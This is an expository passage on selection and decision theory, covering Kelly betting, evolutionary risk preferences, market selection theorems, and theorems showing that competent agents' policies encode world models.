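For a few selection processes, we can calculate which agents survive. The simplest is repeated betting. Suppose a casino keeps offering a gambler an even-money bet that she has a 60% chance of winning. She can stake any part of her money each time, and her winnings and losses carry over to the next bet.

### How much to stake

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out which stake makes a gambler's money grow fastest in the long run. If she always stakes a fraction $f$, each win multiplies her money by $1+f$ and each loss multiplies it by $1-f$. Over many bets she wins close to 60% of the time, so the logarithm of her wealth grows at an average rate per bet of

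$$G(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f).$$

This is highest when $0.6/(1+f) = 0.4/(1-f)$, which gives $f = 0.2$, so she should stake 20% of her money each time. Her growth rate is then about 0.020 per bet, which doubles her money roughly every 34 bets. For an even-money bet with probability $p$ of winning, the best stake is a fraction $2p-1$ of her money, or nothing if $p$ is below one half. Staking more can be worse than not playing. If she stakes 40%, $G$ is about −0.002, so her money shrinks in the long run, although each bet adds 8% to it on average.

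A gambler who maximizes expected wealth stakes everything on each bet, because every dollar she stakes returns $1.20 on average. After 20 bets, her average wealth is 38 times what she started with, compared with 2.2 times for someone who stakes 20% each time. But she has only about one chance in 27,000 of ending up with a million times her starting money, and otherwise she has nothing. If she never stops betting, she eventually goes broke with probability 1.

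Her preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so obeying the axioms doesn't ensure survival. Her utility equals her wealth, and the dean could not take any money from her with a money pump. Over any fixed number of bets, her strategy isn't even dominated, because if she wins every time she ends up richer than anyone who staked less.

The gambler who stakes 20% behaves as if her utility were the logarithm of her wealth. Ferguson proves in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* that such a gambler can maximize the expected logarithm one bet at a time, without looking ahead, even if the odds vary between bets. But she need not value money this way, since someone who merely followed a rule to stake 20% would do equally well. Kelly stressed that the logarithm comes in only because the logarithms of successive returns add up, so the law of large numbers applies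 to them.

The rule depends on reinvestment. In one of Kelly's examples, a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return, and he will eventually overtake anyone who divides it differently. Kelly's proof of the rule covers only rivals who also bet fixed fractions of their money. Thorp's *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (1975) credits Leo Breiman with a much more general version.

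The rule also depends on a long run. Suppose 1,000 gamblers start with a dollar each and stake all their money on every bet, while another 1,000 stake 20% of theirs. After ten bets, about six of the first group have any money left, but each of those six has $1,024. Nobody in the second group can have more than $6.19. A selector who kept the three richest gamblers then would nearly always keep three who stake everything. After forty bets, the chance that anyone in the first group still has money is less than one in 700,000.

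Economists have disagreed about a similar case, whether overconfident traders survive in a market. Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued that they survive as a group, because a lucky few grow rich fast enough to make up for the rest. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) show in a simpler model that this kind of argument works only if the number of traders goes to infinity before time does. In any finite group, the overconfident traders' share of wealth eventually goes to zero.

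### Offspring and the weather

The 1,000 reckless gamblers could have saved themselves by pooling their money after every round. Their wins and losses would have nearly cancelled, and their joint wealth would have grown by close to 20% per bet. Reproduction has a similar effect, because the number of offspring in the next generation is a sum over many parents.

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, asks which attitude to risk this favours. Suppose each parent of a certain type has either 1 or 3 offspring, with equal chances and independently of the other parents. In a large population these numbers average out, and the type doubles every generation. Now suppose instead that the weather gives every parent the same number of offspring in each generation. The type then stays the same size in half the generations and triples in the other half, so its typical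 growth factor is $\sqrt{1 \cdot 3} \approx 1.73$. Compare a rival type whose parents have 1.9 offspring for certain (the fraction keeps the arithmetic simple). Over 100 generations, the risky type outgrows this rival by a factor of about 170 if the risks are independent. If the weather sets the number for everyone, the rival typically outgrows the risky type by a factor of about 10,000.

When the environment stays the same and parents' risks are independent, selection favours an expected utility maximizer. The winning type maximizes its expected number of offspring, so its utility for food is the number of offspring that the food supports. Suppose this number rises as the square root of the food, so that one unit supports one offspring and four units support two. The winning type then prefers 2.5 units for certain to an even chance of 1 or 4, because 2.5 units support 1.58 offspring and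 the gamble supports 1.5 on average.

This result fails in a changing environment. An individual parent of either of the two risky types faces the same lottery, with a 50% chance of 1 offspring and a 50% chance of 3. If the outcomes are offspring counts, the favoured behaviour would have to rank this lottery both above and below a sure 1.9 offspring. By transitivity, the lottery would be better than itself, so no utility function over offspring counts fits the favoured behaviour.

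If we try to distinguish the two cases by recording the weather, independence fails. Let the wet gamble give 3 offspring in wet years and 1 in dry years, and let the dry gamble do the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally common, a type that always takes either gamble grows by a factor of about 1.73 a year, so a sure 1.9 is better than the wet gamble. Now suppose each parent tosses its own coin and takes the dry gamble on tails. Independence requires that on heads, a sure 1.9 still be better than the wet gamble. But if parents take the wet gamble on heads, they average 2 offspring every year. If they take the sure 1.9 instead, they average 1.45 in wet years and 2.45 in dry ones, so the type grows by a factor of only $\sqrt{1.45 \cdot 2.45} \approx 1.88$ a year.

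Robson points out that the favoured type may even choose a gamble that looks plainly worse. It prefers an independent draw of 1 or 3 offspring to a shared draw of 1 or 3.5, because the type grows by a factor of only 1.87 under the shared draw. A parent that cared only about its own number of offspring would choose the shared draw.

Expected utility can again represent the ranking if we redefine the outcome as the average number of offspring per parent of the type in a given year. The independent gamble then becomes a sure 2, while the shared one remains an even chance of 1 or 3. With logarithmic utility, the independent gamble is worth 0.69, the sure 1.9 is worth 0.64 and the shared gamble is worth 0.55, which is the right order. The logarithm applies here for the same reason it applied to the gambler, since years of good and bad weather multiply the population as wins and losses multiply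 her money.

Heller and Nehama describe an equivalent approach in which each parent maximizes its expected *relative* fitness. One offspring in a year when parents average one then counts for as much as three in a year when they average three. This makes the value of an outcome depend on how everyone else fared. Broome's Maurice also defended his preferences by redescribing outcomes, and we had to judge whether his distinctions were reasonable. Here the model of population growth determines which distinction matters.

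Some shared risks don't require this. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes environmental variation, which changes birth and death rates, from natural disasters, which kill part of the population at once. In its model, the best behaviour maximizes a sum with a separate term for each, and the term for environmental variation is an ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

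### Circular choices that maximize fitness

Selection can also favour choices that look circular. The biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer argued in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007) that this can happen because an option an animal passes up today may still be available later, when it can serve as insurance against bad luck.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A bird has to find food on at least one of two days, and if it survives it will have 10 young on average. There are three feeding sites. The bird has a 90% chance of finding food at the safe site, 60% at the middling one and 30% at the risky one. On the first day only, the middling site also offers a chance to mate worth 0.2 extra young, and the risky site offers one worth 1.2. The bird can reach two of the sites, the same two on both days, and if it is hungry on the second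 day it goes to the safer of them. Its expected number of young is:

| Sites within reach | Safer site first | Riskier site first |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and middling | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Middling and risky | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| Safe and risky | 9.9 | 10.5 |

In the last case, a bird that starts at the risky site has only a $0.7 \cdot 0.1 = 0.07$ probability of finding no food on either day. It can expect 9.3 young from surviving and 1.2 from mating.

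The fittest bird therefore chooses safe over middling, middling over risky, and risky over safe. This is the same pattern as the academic's, but the bird loses nothing by it. Visiting the risky site with the safe one in reserve is a different option from visiting it with only the middling one in reserve. If all three sites are within reach, the bird starts at the risky one and keeps the safe one for the next day. Its choices look inconsistent only if we record the first site it chooses and ignore what remains available.

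Animals sometimes make cyclic choices. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that, at certain doses, nematode worms prefer one odour to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Majority voting can produce such cycles when voters have different rankings, but differences between individual worms' rankings don't explain this one. The paper traces the cycle to how single sensory neurons process odours, so it gives no reason to think that the cycle helps the worms reproduce.

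However, many studies have found transitive choices. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* lists examples in primates, birds, fish, bees and even slime moulds. Male fruit flies' choices among females of ten inbred strains formed a single ranking. The nematode paper adds that transitive choices between pairs don't establish utility maximization, because they don't test whether an animal prefers more of a good to less.

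### Traders who lose their money

According to the market selection hypothesis, competition works like natural selection, shifting resources towards people and firms that behave as if they were rational. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the hypothesis to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman. Alchian argued in 1950 that a firm survives by making positive profits, whatever its reasoning, and that it only has to beat its actual competitors, so it can survive without maximizing profits. Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that selection helps to justify the assumption that firms maximize profits.

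But maximizing profits can put a firm out of business. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms that maximize the expected discounted value of their dividends. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest. Eventually a run of losses exceeds its reserve and it goes bankrupt, while a firm that keeps more of its earnings has some chance of surviving forever.

For traders in financial markets, there is a more favourable theorem. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that patience and beliefs alone determine who survives. Their 2008 survey sets out the assumptions for markets of this kind:

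- A finite number of traders live forever and trade one consumption good. In each period, one of a finite number of states occurs.
- Each trader maximizes the expected sum of her discounted utility, according to her own beliefs. Her discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, measures her patience.
- Each utility function has a continuous derivative, is strictly increasing and strictly concave, and gives additional consumption unlimited marginal value as consumption approaches zero.
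- Every trader has a positive income in every period and state, and the total supply of the good always stays between two positive bounds.
- Every finite sequence of states has a positive probability, both in reality and in every trader's beliefs.
- Markets are complete, which means that traders can exchange consumption between any two dates and states. It is enough that in each period they can buy, for every possible next state, a claim that pays only if that state occurs.

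In the simplest case, the states are independent draws from fixed probabilities $\rho_s$, and trader $i$ believes that the probabilities are $\rho_{i,s}$. Her survival index is

$$\ln\beta_i - \sum_s \rho_s \ln\frac{\rho_s}{\rho_{i,s}}.$$

The sum, called relative entropy, is zero if her beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. With probability 1, consumption goes to zero for any trader whose index is below the highest in the market.

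Suppose state A has a probability of 0.6 and state B a probability of 0.4. One trader knows this, and another thinks A has a probability of 0.7. Both have logarithmic utility, the same patience and, at first, the same wealth. Each divides her savings between claims that pay out in A and claims that pay out in B, in proportion to her beliefs, so the price of a claim on A starts at their average belief, 0.65. After one period, the second trader's share of their joint wealth rises to 53.8% if A occurs and falls to 42.9% if B occurs. The logarithm of the ratio of her wealth to the other trader's falls by 0.0226 per period on average, which halves the ratio about every 31 periods. As her share shrinks, the price moves towards 0.6.

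The first trader is following the Kelly rule. At even odds, putting 60% of one's money on A and 40% on B has the same effect as staking 20% on A and holding back the rest. But the 2006 theorem doesn't require logarithmic utility. With complete markets, no trades remain that would benefit everyone, and this implies that after $t$ periods

$$\frac{u_2'(c_2)}{u_1'(c_1)} = k\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}\right)^t \frac{p_1(h)}{p_2(h)},$$

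where $u_i'(c_i)$ is the marginal utility of trader $i$'s consumption, $p_i(h)$ is the probability she gave in advance to the history $h$ that actually occurred, and $k$ is a constant. If the traders are equally patient and the second has less accurate beliefs, the right-hand side grows without limit. The first trader can never consume more than the total supply, so her marginal utility can't fall to zero. The second trader's must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if her consumption goes to zero. The shape of her utility function affects how fast this happens, but not whether it does.

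The theorem's assumptions exclude the gambler who stakes everything, so she is not a counterexample. Her utility is linear in money, which means a dollar is worth no more to her when she is nearly broke. The theorem applies to agents with many different degrees of caution, as long as they are not indifferent to ruin.

Traders' freedom to choose how much they save also matters. Blume and Easley describe their earlier result on markets that select among rules for saving and investing. Among traders who save at the same rate, one who invests to maximize expected logarithmic utility with correct beliefs is hard to beat. Other expected utility maximizers can lose their wealth to traders whose rules don't maximize expected utility with correct beliefs for any utility function.

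Patience can outweigh accuracy. If the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and the mistaken one 0.98, their indices are about −0.051 and −0.043, so the accurate trader vanishes. If the total supply is the same in both states, the price of the claim on A then settles at 0.7.

Even a trader who learns the truth can vanish from the market. Suppose two equally patient traders update by Bayes's rule and start with the truth among the possibilities they consider, but one has more unknown parameters to estimate. Blume and Easley show that both learn the truth, but the one with more parameters learns more slowly and vanishes. With logarithmic utility and one extra parameter, the slower learner's wealth relative to the other's falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, or by a factor of about ten between the hundredth period and the ten-thousandth.

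### When accurate traders lose

If markets are incomplete, a trader with accurate beliefs may be unable to bet on them. Blume and Easley give an example in which two traders can save only by buying a single asset. They are equally patient and have the same utility function, proportional to the square root of consumption. The asset doubles their money each period. The accurate trader expects this, but the optimist expects it to triple their money, so the accurate trader saves 25% of her wealth and the optimist 37.5%. Both earn the same actual return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's rises by a factor of 1.5 each period. If they start equal, the accurate trader has only 2.5% of their joint wealth after nine periods.

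The first trader saves the right amount for her preferences. She would also like to bet against the second trader's forecast, but no available claim lets her do so. If each trader instead gave both forecasts some probability, adding the missing claims would make the optimist vanish.

Growth can reverse the result too. Suppose an economy grows by 2% per period and has two equally patient traders. One has accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility. The other thinks that A has a probability of 0.65 and has square-root utility. Her error lowers her index by 0.0054, but in a growing economy Blume and Easley add a term for the shape of the utility function, which gives her an advantage of 0.01. She drives out the accurate trader because her utility function makes her willing to postpone more of her consumption.

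Limiting total consumption may not prevent this if there are very many traders. *Market selection in large economies (2019)* considers traders who are each infinitesimally small, so any one trader's consumption can grow without limit relative to its starting level, even though total consumption can't. The shape of the utility function therefore matters for survival again.

### What survivors may still want

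The market theorem assumes that traders maximize expected utility, so it can't show that markets produce such traders. Work by Scott Condie, which Blume and Easley describe, suggests that markets don't always do so. He considers traders who judge each portfolio by its worst expected utility over a set of probabilities. If total supply never varies and their own incomes are free of risk, these traders can survive alongside an expected utility maximizer with correct beliefs by refusing to trade. They vanish if total supply varies and the true probabilities are well inside their set.

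The theorem also applies only to beliefs about the states on which claims pay out. A trader who prices wheat perfectly can believe anything about the afterlife, as long as this doesn't affect her saving or her trades. If everyone in the market is wrong about wheat, selection favours whoever is least wrong, after adjusting for differences in patience.

Market selection does not favor one way of spending money over another. If two traders are equally patient and accurate, one who buys yachts has no advantage over one who funds hospitals. The market does select for patience, though, which is part of what a trader wants. In the biological models, selection determines how a type should trade one gamble against another, but not its motives. A bird might go to the risky site because it wants young, because it likes company, or because seeing the safe site triggers a reflex.

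## World models that competent behaviour requires

A bird that reliably flies to the best feeding site must contain something that reflects which site is best, or it would be right only by luck. Several theorems make this idea precise. They assume that an agent is competent and derive what information about its surroundings it must contain. It isn't obvious that a competent agent must contain much. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent machines can do without internal models, because they can sense the world directly and react to it.

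### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator, such as a thermostat, observes the state $S$ of some system and chooses a response $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

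$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z).$$

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it is higher when the outcome is harder to predict.

Conant and Ashby prove that a good regulator that is no more complicated than necessary always gives the same response to the same state. If it varied between responses that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. If the responses lead to the same outcome, varying them adds complexity without lowering the entropy. So $R$ is a function of $S$, which Conant and Ashby interpret as a model of the system.

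But the function can ignore the system. Suppose a wine cellar stays at 12 degrees as long as its door is shut, whatever the weather. A caretaker who always keeps the door shut is a good regulator, and his rule assigns "shut" to rain, frost and sunshine. Richens and colleagues therefore don't regard the theorem as meaningful evidence of a model. A caretaker who froze the wine to −20 degrees every day would also count as a good regulator, because entropy measures only how much the outcome varies.

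Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) changes the set-up and calls the new result the "Gooder Regulator Theorem". The regulator now maximizes expected utility. It receives data about the state, rather than seeing the state directly, and stores a summary of the data. It learns which task it faces only after storing the summary, and must choose its response based on the summary and the task alone.

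Imagine the caretaker reads the weather reports on Sunday, keeps a short note and throws the reports away. On Monday he learns which plants he has to look after that night. For example, he should cover tomatoes if the chance of frost is above 10%, and cabbages if it is above 60%. If he only ever looked after tomatoes, he could just write "cover" or "don't cover". But suppose there is a plant for every threshold. If two sets of reports imply different chances of frost, some plant has a threshold between them, so he needs a different note for each. The note must therefore determine the probability of frost.

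The summary must determine the probability of every possible state given the data, provided the tasks vary enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different responses in at least one task. This is a much better reason to call the summary a model than Conant and Ashby had, but the proof requires the regulator to be exactly optimal.

### Reading a probability off a choice

Richens and colleagues prove a related theorem for agents that may fail often. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in, the transition probabilities don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other.

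The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action in one of them, either now, on the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these sub-goals, to be achieved in order, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of $\delta$ if, for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

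To see how such an agent reveals a probability, take the maintenance robot, and suppose its repairs succeed with probability 0.7. The machine keeps breaking down, so the robot can always try again. Its goal offers two alternatives:

- turn left first, then attempt ten repairs, of which at most $k$ succeed;
- turn right first, then attempt ten repairs, of which more than $k$ succeed.

The robot can't influence how many of its attempts succeed, so all it can do is turn towards the likelier alternative.

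| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes (left) | Chance of more than $k$ successes (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect robot turns right when $k$ is 6 and left when $k$ is 7. So we raise $k$ one step at a time until the robot turns left. That value of $k$ is the median number of successes, and dividing it by ten gives an estimate of 0.7. We need only the robot's first move for each goal, and the robot never has to touch the machine.

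An imperfect robot may switch at a different value, but only a nearby one. With a failure rate of 0.1, it still has to turn right when $k$ is 6, because 0.35 is less than nine tenths of 0.65. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may turn either way when $k$ is 6 or 7, but it must turn right when $k$ is 5 and left when $k$ is 8. Its first left turn could come at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate would be from 0.6 to 0.8.

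We can reconstruct all the transition probabilities by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 such combinations. If each goal involved 50 attempts instead of ten, we could find each switching point in about six questions by repeatedly halving the range.

### How accurate the model has to be

Suppose the goal involves $m$ attempts, each of which succeeds with probability $P$. The number of successes $X$ then has a mean of $mP$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{mP(1-P)}$. Let $k^*$ be the value at which the agent first turns left. It turned right just before, and its failure rate is at most $\delta$, so the chances of $X \le k^*$ and of $X \ge k^*$ must both be at least

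$$\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the chance that a variable is $t$ or more standard deviations above its mean is at most $1/(1+t^2)$, and the same bound holds below the mean, so $k^*$ is within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of $mP$.

Each attempt takes up two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the result. The first turn adds another, so $n = 2m+1$. If we write $\hat P$ for the estimate $k^*/m$, we get

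$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.037 at a depth of 401. Making the goals about four times as long halves this bound.

The result also applies to agents that are far from optimal. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal agent, but goals of depth 901 still give the same bound of 0.075. For agents that rarely fail, Richens and colleagues derive a better approximation, whose error shrinks roughly like $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

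The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If an action causes an accident once in a thousand times, the error bound at $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.0047, almost five times the probability of the accident. An agent can therefore meet the standard of competence and still treat the accident as impossible. This seems an important limitation on using the recovered model to check whether a plan is safe.

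The formula would require dividing by zero at a depth of 1. Richens and colleagues show that no other method would do better for agents that are good only at goals they must achieve on the next step. Such an agent's policy gives the action most likely to lead to each set of target states. But the same policy would also be optimal if all actions had identical effects, in which case any particular transition could have any probability from 0 to 1.

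The policy still lets us compare probabilities. If the agent takes the left-hand door to get to the kitchen, that door is at least as likely to lead there as the right-hand one, but we can't tell whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 2% and 1%.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. For each amount of experience, they trained ten agents on different random data and averaged the results.

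With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 after 500 steps to 0.034 after 10,000. Longer goals helped very little, as the best-trained agents' average error was still 0.031 at a depth of 600.

These errors can be compared with the error from guessing zero for every transition. Because the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, that guess has an average error of only 0.05 across all 2,000 transitions. If the reported average covers all of them, as the paper's description suggests, the recovered model was worse than this guess for the least experienced agents and better for the most experienced. If it covers only transitions that can occur, the guess has an average error of at least 0.2, and the recovered model was always better.

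Every agent failed completely at some goals, so $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the probabilities fairly well, because the agents' average regret was low. The average error shrank roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed within 0.04.

The agents in this experiment learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The recovery procedure used only their choices, so it is a fair test of whether one can recover a model from a policy. The experiment doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model end up containing one.

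### Changed environments and causes

An agent can also be general by continuing to pursue one goal as its environment changes. Richens and Everitt proved a theorem about this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the idea with a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner, which makes the room even colder. To cope with every such change, a controller would have to keep track of what each device does.

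The theorem is about an agent whose utility depends on its decision and on a network of variables that influence one another. An experimenter can fix a variable, change its value by a rule, or hide some of the agent's observations. The experimenter tells the agent about each change. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ after every such change, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of the variables that matter for its utility. When $\delta$ is small, the model's error grows in proportion to $\delta$. When $\delta$ is zero, the decisions determine exactly which of these variables influence which, and how likely each combination of values is. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions include environments where effects cancel each other exactly.

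The proof again uses switching points. Suppose drug A helps only patients with a certain gene, and drug B helps only patients without it. We know that B cures 60% of the patients it can help, and we want to find the corresponding rate $x$ for A. We vary the proportion $\alpha$ of patients with the gene, telling the doctor the value of $\alpha$ each time but not which patients have the gene. A perfect doctor switches from B to A when $\alpha x = 0.6(1-\alpha)$. If she switches at $\alpha = 0.4$, then $x$ must be 0.9.

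This theorem assumes that the decision doesn't change the variables on which the utility depends, so it doesn't cover long chains of actions and consequences. But it recovers causal relations that the theorem about goals can't. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan for any goal if it knows the transition probabilities, and that these don't always determine what causes what.

For example, a robot might know how likely fire and smoke are to appear together after each of its actions. It can then plan for any goal that involves fire or smoke without knowing that fire causes smoke. It needs to know this only if its environment changes, such as when someone brings in a smoke machine. Coping with new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

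### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem about goals assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can always see the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between left and right succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best robot, but we learn nothing about repairs from its choices. The new theorem therefore requires a failure rate below one half. The robot must then favour the more likely alternative whenever the difference in probability is large enough, so we can look for the value of $k$ at which its more probable direction changes.

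The estimate is less accurate if the robot randomizes. For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound is about 0.12 with 50 attempts and 0.053 with 200, compared with 0.075 and 0.037 for a robot that doesn't randomize. We also need to know how likely the robot is to turn each way, so in practice we would have to repeat each question many times.

The extension to hidden states applies even if all states look the same to the robot, so it never knows where it is or whether a repair has worked. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. A robot that moves at random will eventually reach the broken machine and attempt a repair, and its route doesn't affect whether the repair succeeds. So after its first turn, moving at random is as good as any other policy. But to make the right first turn, the robot still needs to know roughly how often repairs succeed.

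Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive and suggests that it might be false if slow success counted for less. It is false if the goals concern what the robot observes instead of the real state, because a robot to which everything looks the same can then be optimal without knowing anything about the environment.

Much simpler goals are enough to recover the probabilities from a robot that doesn't randomize. With 50 attempts, the original goals cover more than a thousand trillion possible sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as turning left and then succeeding $r$ times in a row, or turning right and then failing $s$ times in a row. Suppose a perfect robot chooses three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. Then

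$$(1-P)^3 \ge P \ge (1-P)^4,$$

so $P$ is between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer sequences the error shrinks like $(\log n)/n$, which is faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original bound. Richens and colleagues used similar two-sequence goals in their experiment.

### One goal instead of many

A caretaker who looks after nothing but tomatoes needs only a one-word note. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much a policy reveals if we know only that it is the best one for a single goal. The goal is to maximize a reward that depends on the state, and the policy assigns one action to each state. (To keep their notation, $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions.)

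They assume that we start out knowing nothing about the transition probabilities, with every possible environment equally likely. Learning which policy is best then gives us exactly

$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

of information about the environment, where one bit halves the set of possibilities. For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. But describing such an environment takes 1,900 independent numbers, so the policy carries only about one fortieth of a bit for each.

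The proof is a symmetry argument. If one policy is best in an environment, then swapping the effects of its actions with those of a second policy, in each state where the two differ, makes the second policy best. Every policy is therefore best in an equal share of environments, apart from a negligible share in which policies tie for best. There are $5^{20}$ policies, or about 95 trillion, so learning which is best reduces the possible environments to one part in 95 trillion.

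The answer is the same for every non-constant reward function, whether the agent maximizes its total reward over a fixed number of steps, its discounted reward or its long-run average reward. If the agent could start in any state, the result holds even when only the next step counts. This is consistent with the result about agents with immediate goals, because the bits can consist entirely of comparisons between actions.

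Harwood and colleagues also show that the result holds for other starting beliefs, as long as these treat the actions alike. Someone who already expects one action, such as switching off, to be bad in most environments will usually learn less from the best policy, and can never learn more. The result doesn't yet cover policies that are merely good, choose at random or use memory. It also depends on somebody knowing that the policy is the best one, since anyone could write a list of 20 actions without having seen the environment.

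### Whether the theorem assumes its conclusion

Harwood and colleagues accept the theorem's assumptions about goals as valid but find the goals unnatural. They describe success at these goals as equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. If so, a successful agent would unsurprisingly contain a model.

The proof for hidden states strengthens this objection. The robot can act at random after its first turn, so pursuing the goal amounts to answering whether more than seven out of ten repairs are likely to succeed, by turning left or right. Anyone who reliably answers such questions obviously has information about repairs.

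This doesn't make the theorem circular, because its premise is about how often an agent succeeds and its conclusion is about what we can calculate from the agent's choices. It also isn't obvious in advance that an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would reveal anything. But the theorem depends heavily on which goals the agent has to be good at, and being good at long goals is not enough.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between routes, each with several doors that are independently open or locked. It gets one try at each door and fails if any door on its route is locked, so it should choose the route with the highest product of the doors' probabilities of being open. Squaring every probability, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.8 becomes 0.64, would not change which route is best. A robot could therefore choose perfectly between all such routes, however long, and we still couldn't tell from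 its choices whether a door is open 90% or 81% of the time. The ambiguity disappears if some goals require a door to be locked, because the probabilities of open and locked must add up to 1. The diagnostic goals include failures for the same reason, although most robot owners never set goals that require failure.

We also need evidence that the agent is competent at the diagnostic goals, which we can get without knowing the best achievable chance of success. If a robot succeeds at a goal 60% of the time, its failure rate for that goal can't exceed 0.4, because no policy succeeds more than 100% of the time. But anyone who watches a robot attempt 50 repairs can estimate $P$ by counting how many succeed, without examining the policy. For $P = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.071, about the same size as the theorem's bound of 0.075.

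The theorem is therefore most useful when we trust the agent's competence for some other reason, such as its success at many similar goals. Richens and colleagues hope to extract models from agents that understand their environment better than their supervisors do. Those supervisors would have to trust the agent's competence at goals nobody has tested.

### A model in the policy

The theorem shows that a competent agent's policy approximately determines the transition probabilities, but the agent need not use these probabilities to plan. Suppose a taxi company has a list that ranks a city's taxi stands by their distance from each address. With enough addresses and stands, a surveyor could draw a rough map from the list, although the dispatcher only ever looks up addresses. In principle, a robot could satisfy the theorem in the same way, by looking up its first move for each goal in an enormous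 table.

Richens and colleagues say they do not prove that the agent uses the model, or anything deeper about what it knows. The method can also miss a model that exists. An agent with accurate information about its environment might plan so badly that it fails at most goals, and its choices would then reveal little about what it knows.

Another version of the theorem recovers what the agent believes. It assumes that the agent does well by the standards of its own world model, whether or not that model is accurate. The same procedure then returns the agent's model, with the same bound on the error. This version is closer to Savage's theorem but allows the agent to plan imperfectly. However, it assumes from the start that the agent has a world model.

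Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Model-free methods in machine learning train a policy directly, without building an explicit model of the environment. The theorem doesn't rule out such methods, but it implies that if they produce a sufficiently general agent, its policy will encode a model. It also implies that producing such an agent is at least as hard as learning how the environment works. If this can't be learned from the available data, no training method can guarantee success at long, varied goals.

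The proof doesn't involve a training process, so it applies equally to an agent that learned the probabilities from experience and to one whose programmer typed them in.

Training might also produce a different kind of competence from the one the theorem assumes. The diagnostic goals force the robot to choose a direction before it has tried any repairs, so it has to know in advance how likely a repair is to succeed. An owner who lets new robots practise for an hour might be just as happy with one that starts out knowing nothing about repairs and learns quickly. We couldn't infer anything about how often repairs succeed from what that robot does before it practises.

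## Memory, modules and internal structure

Nayebi proves lower bounds on what agents must remember if they can't see the whole state of their surroundings. Memory matters for these agents because two situations may look identical but call for different actions.

### Prediction as a bet

Suppose the maintenance robot finds a stopped machine and can't see inside it. An experimenter asks whether the machine will start within a minute if somebody presses the reset button. The robot bets "yes" or "no", the experimenter presses the button either way, and the robot succeeds if its bet was right. Nayebi's tests all have this form, with a fixed series of actions, a set of possible observations, and a bet on whether the observations that follow will belong to the set.

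Let the likelier answer have a probability of $1/2 + m$, where $m$ is the test's margin. An agent that always bets on it succeeds with that probability, which is the best possible. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability $w$, it succeeds with probability $1/2 + m - 2mw$. Its regret, as a fraction of the best, is therefore

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

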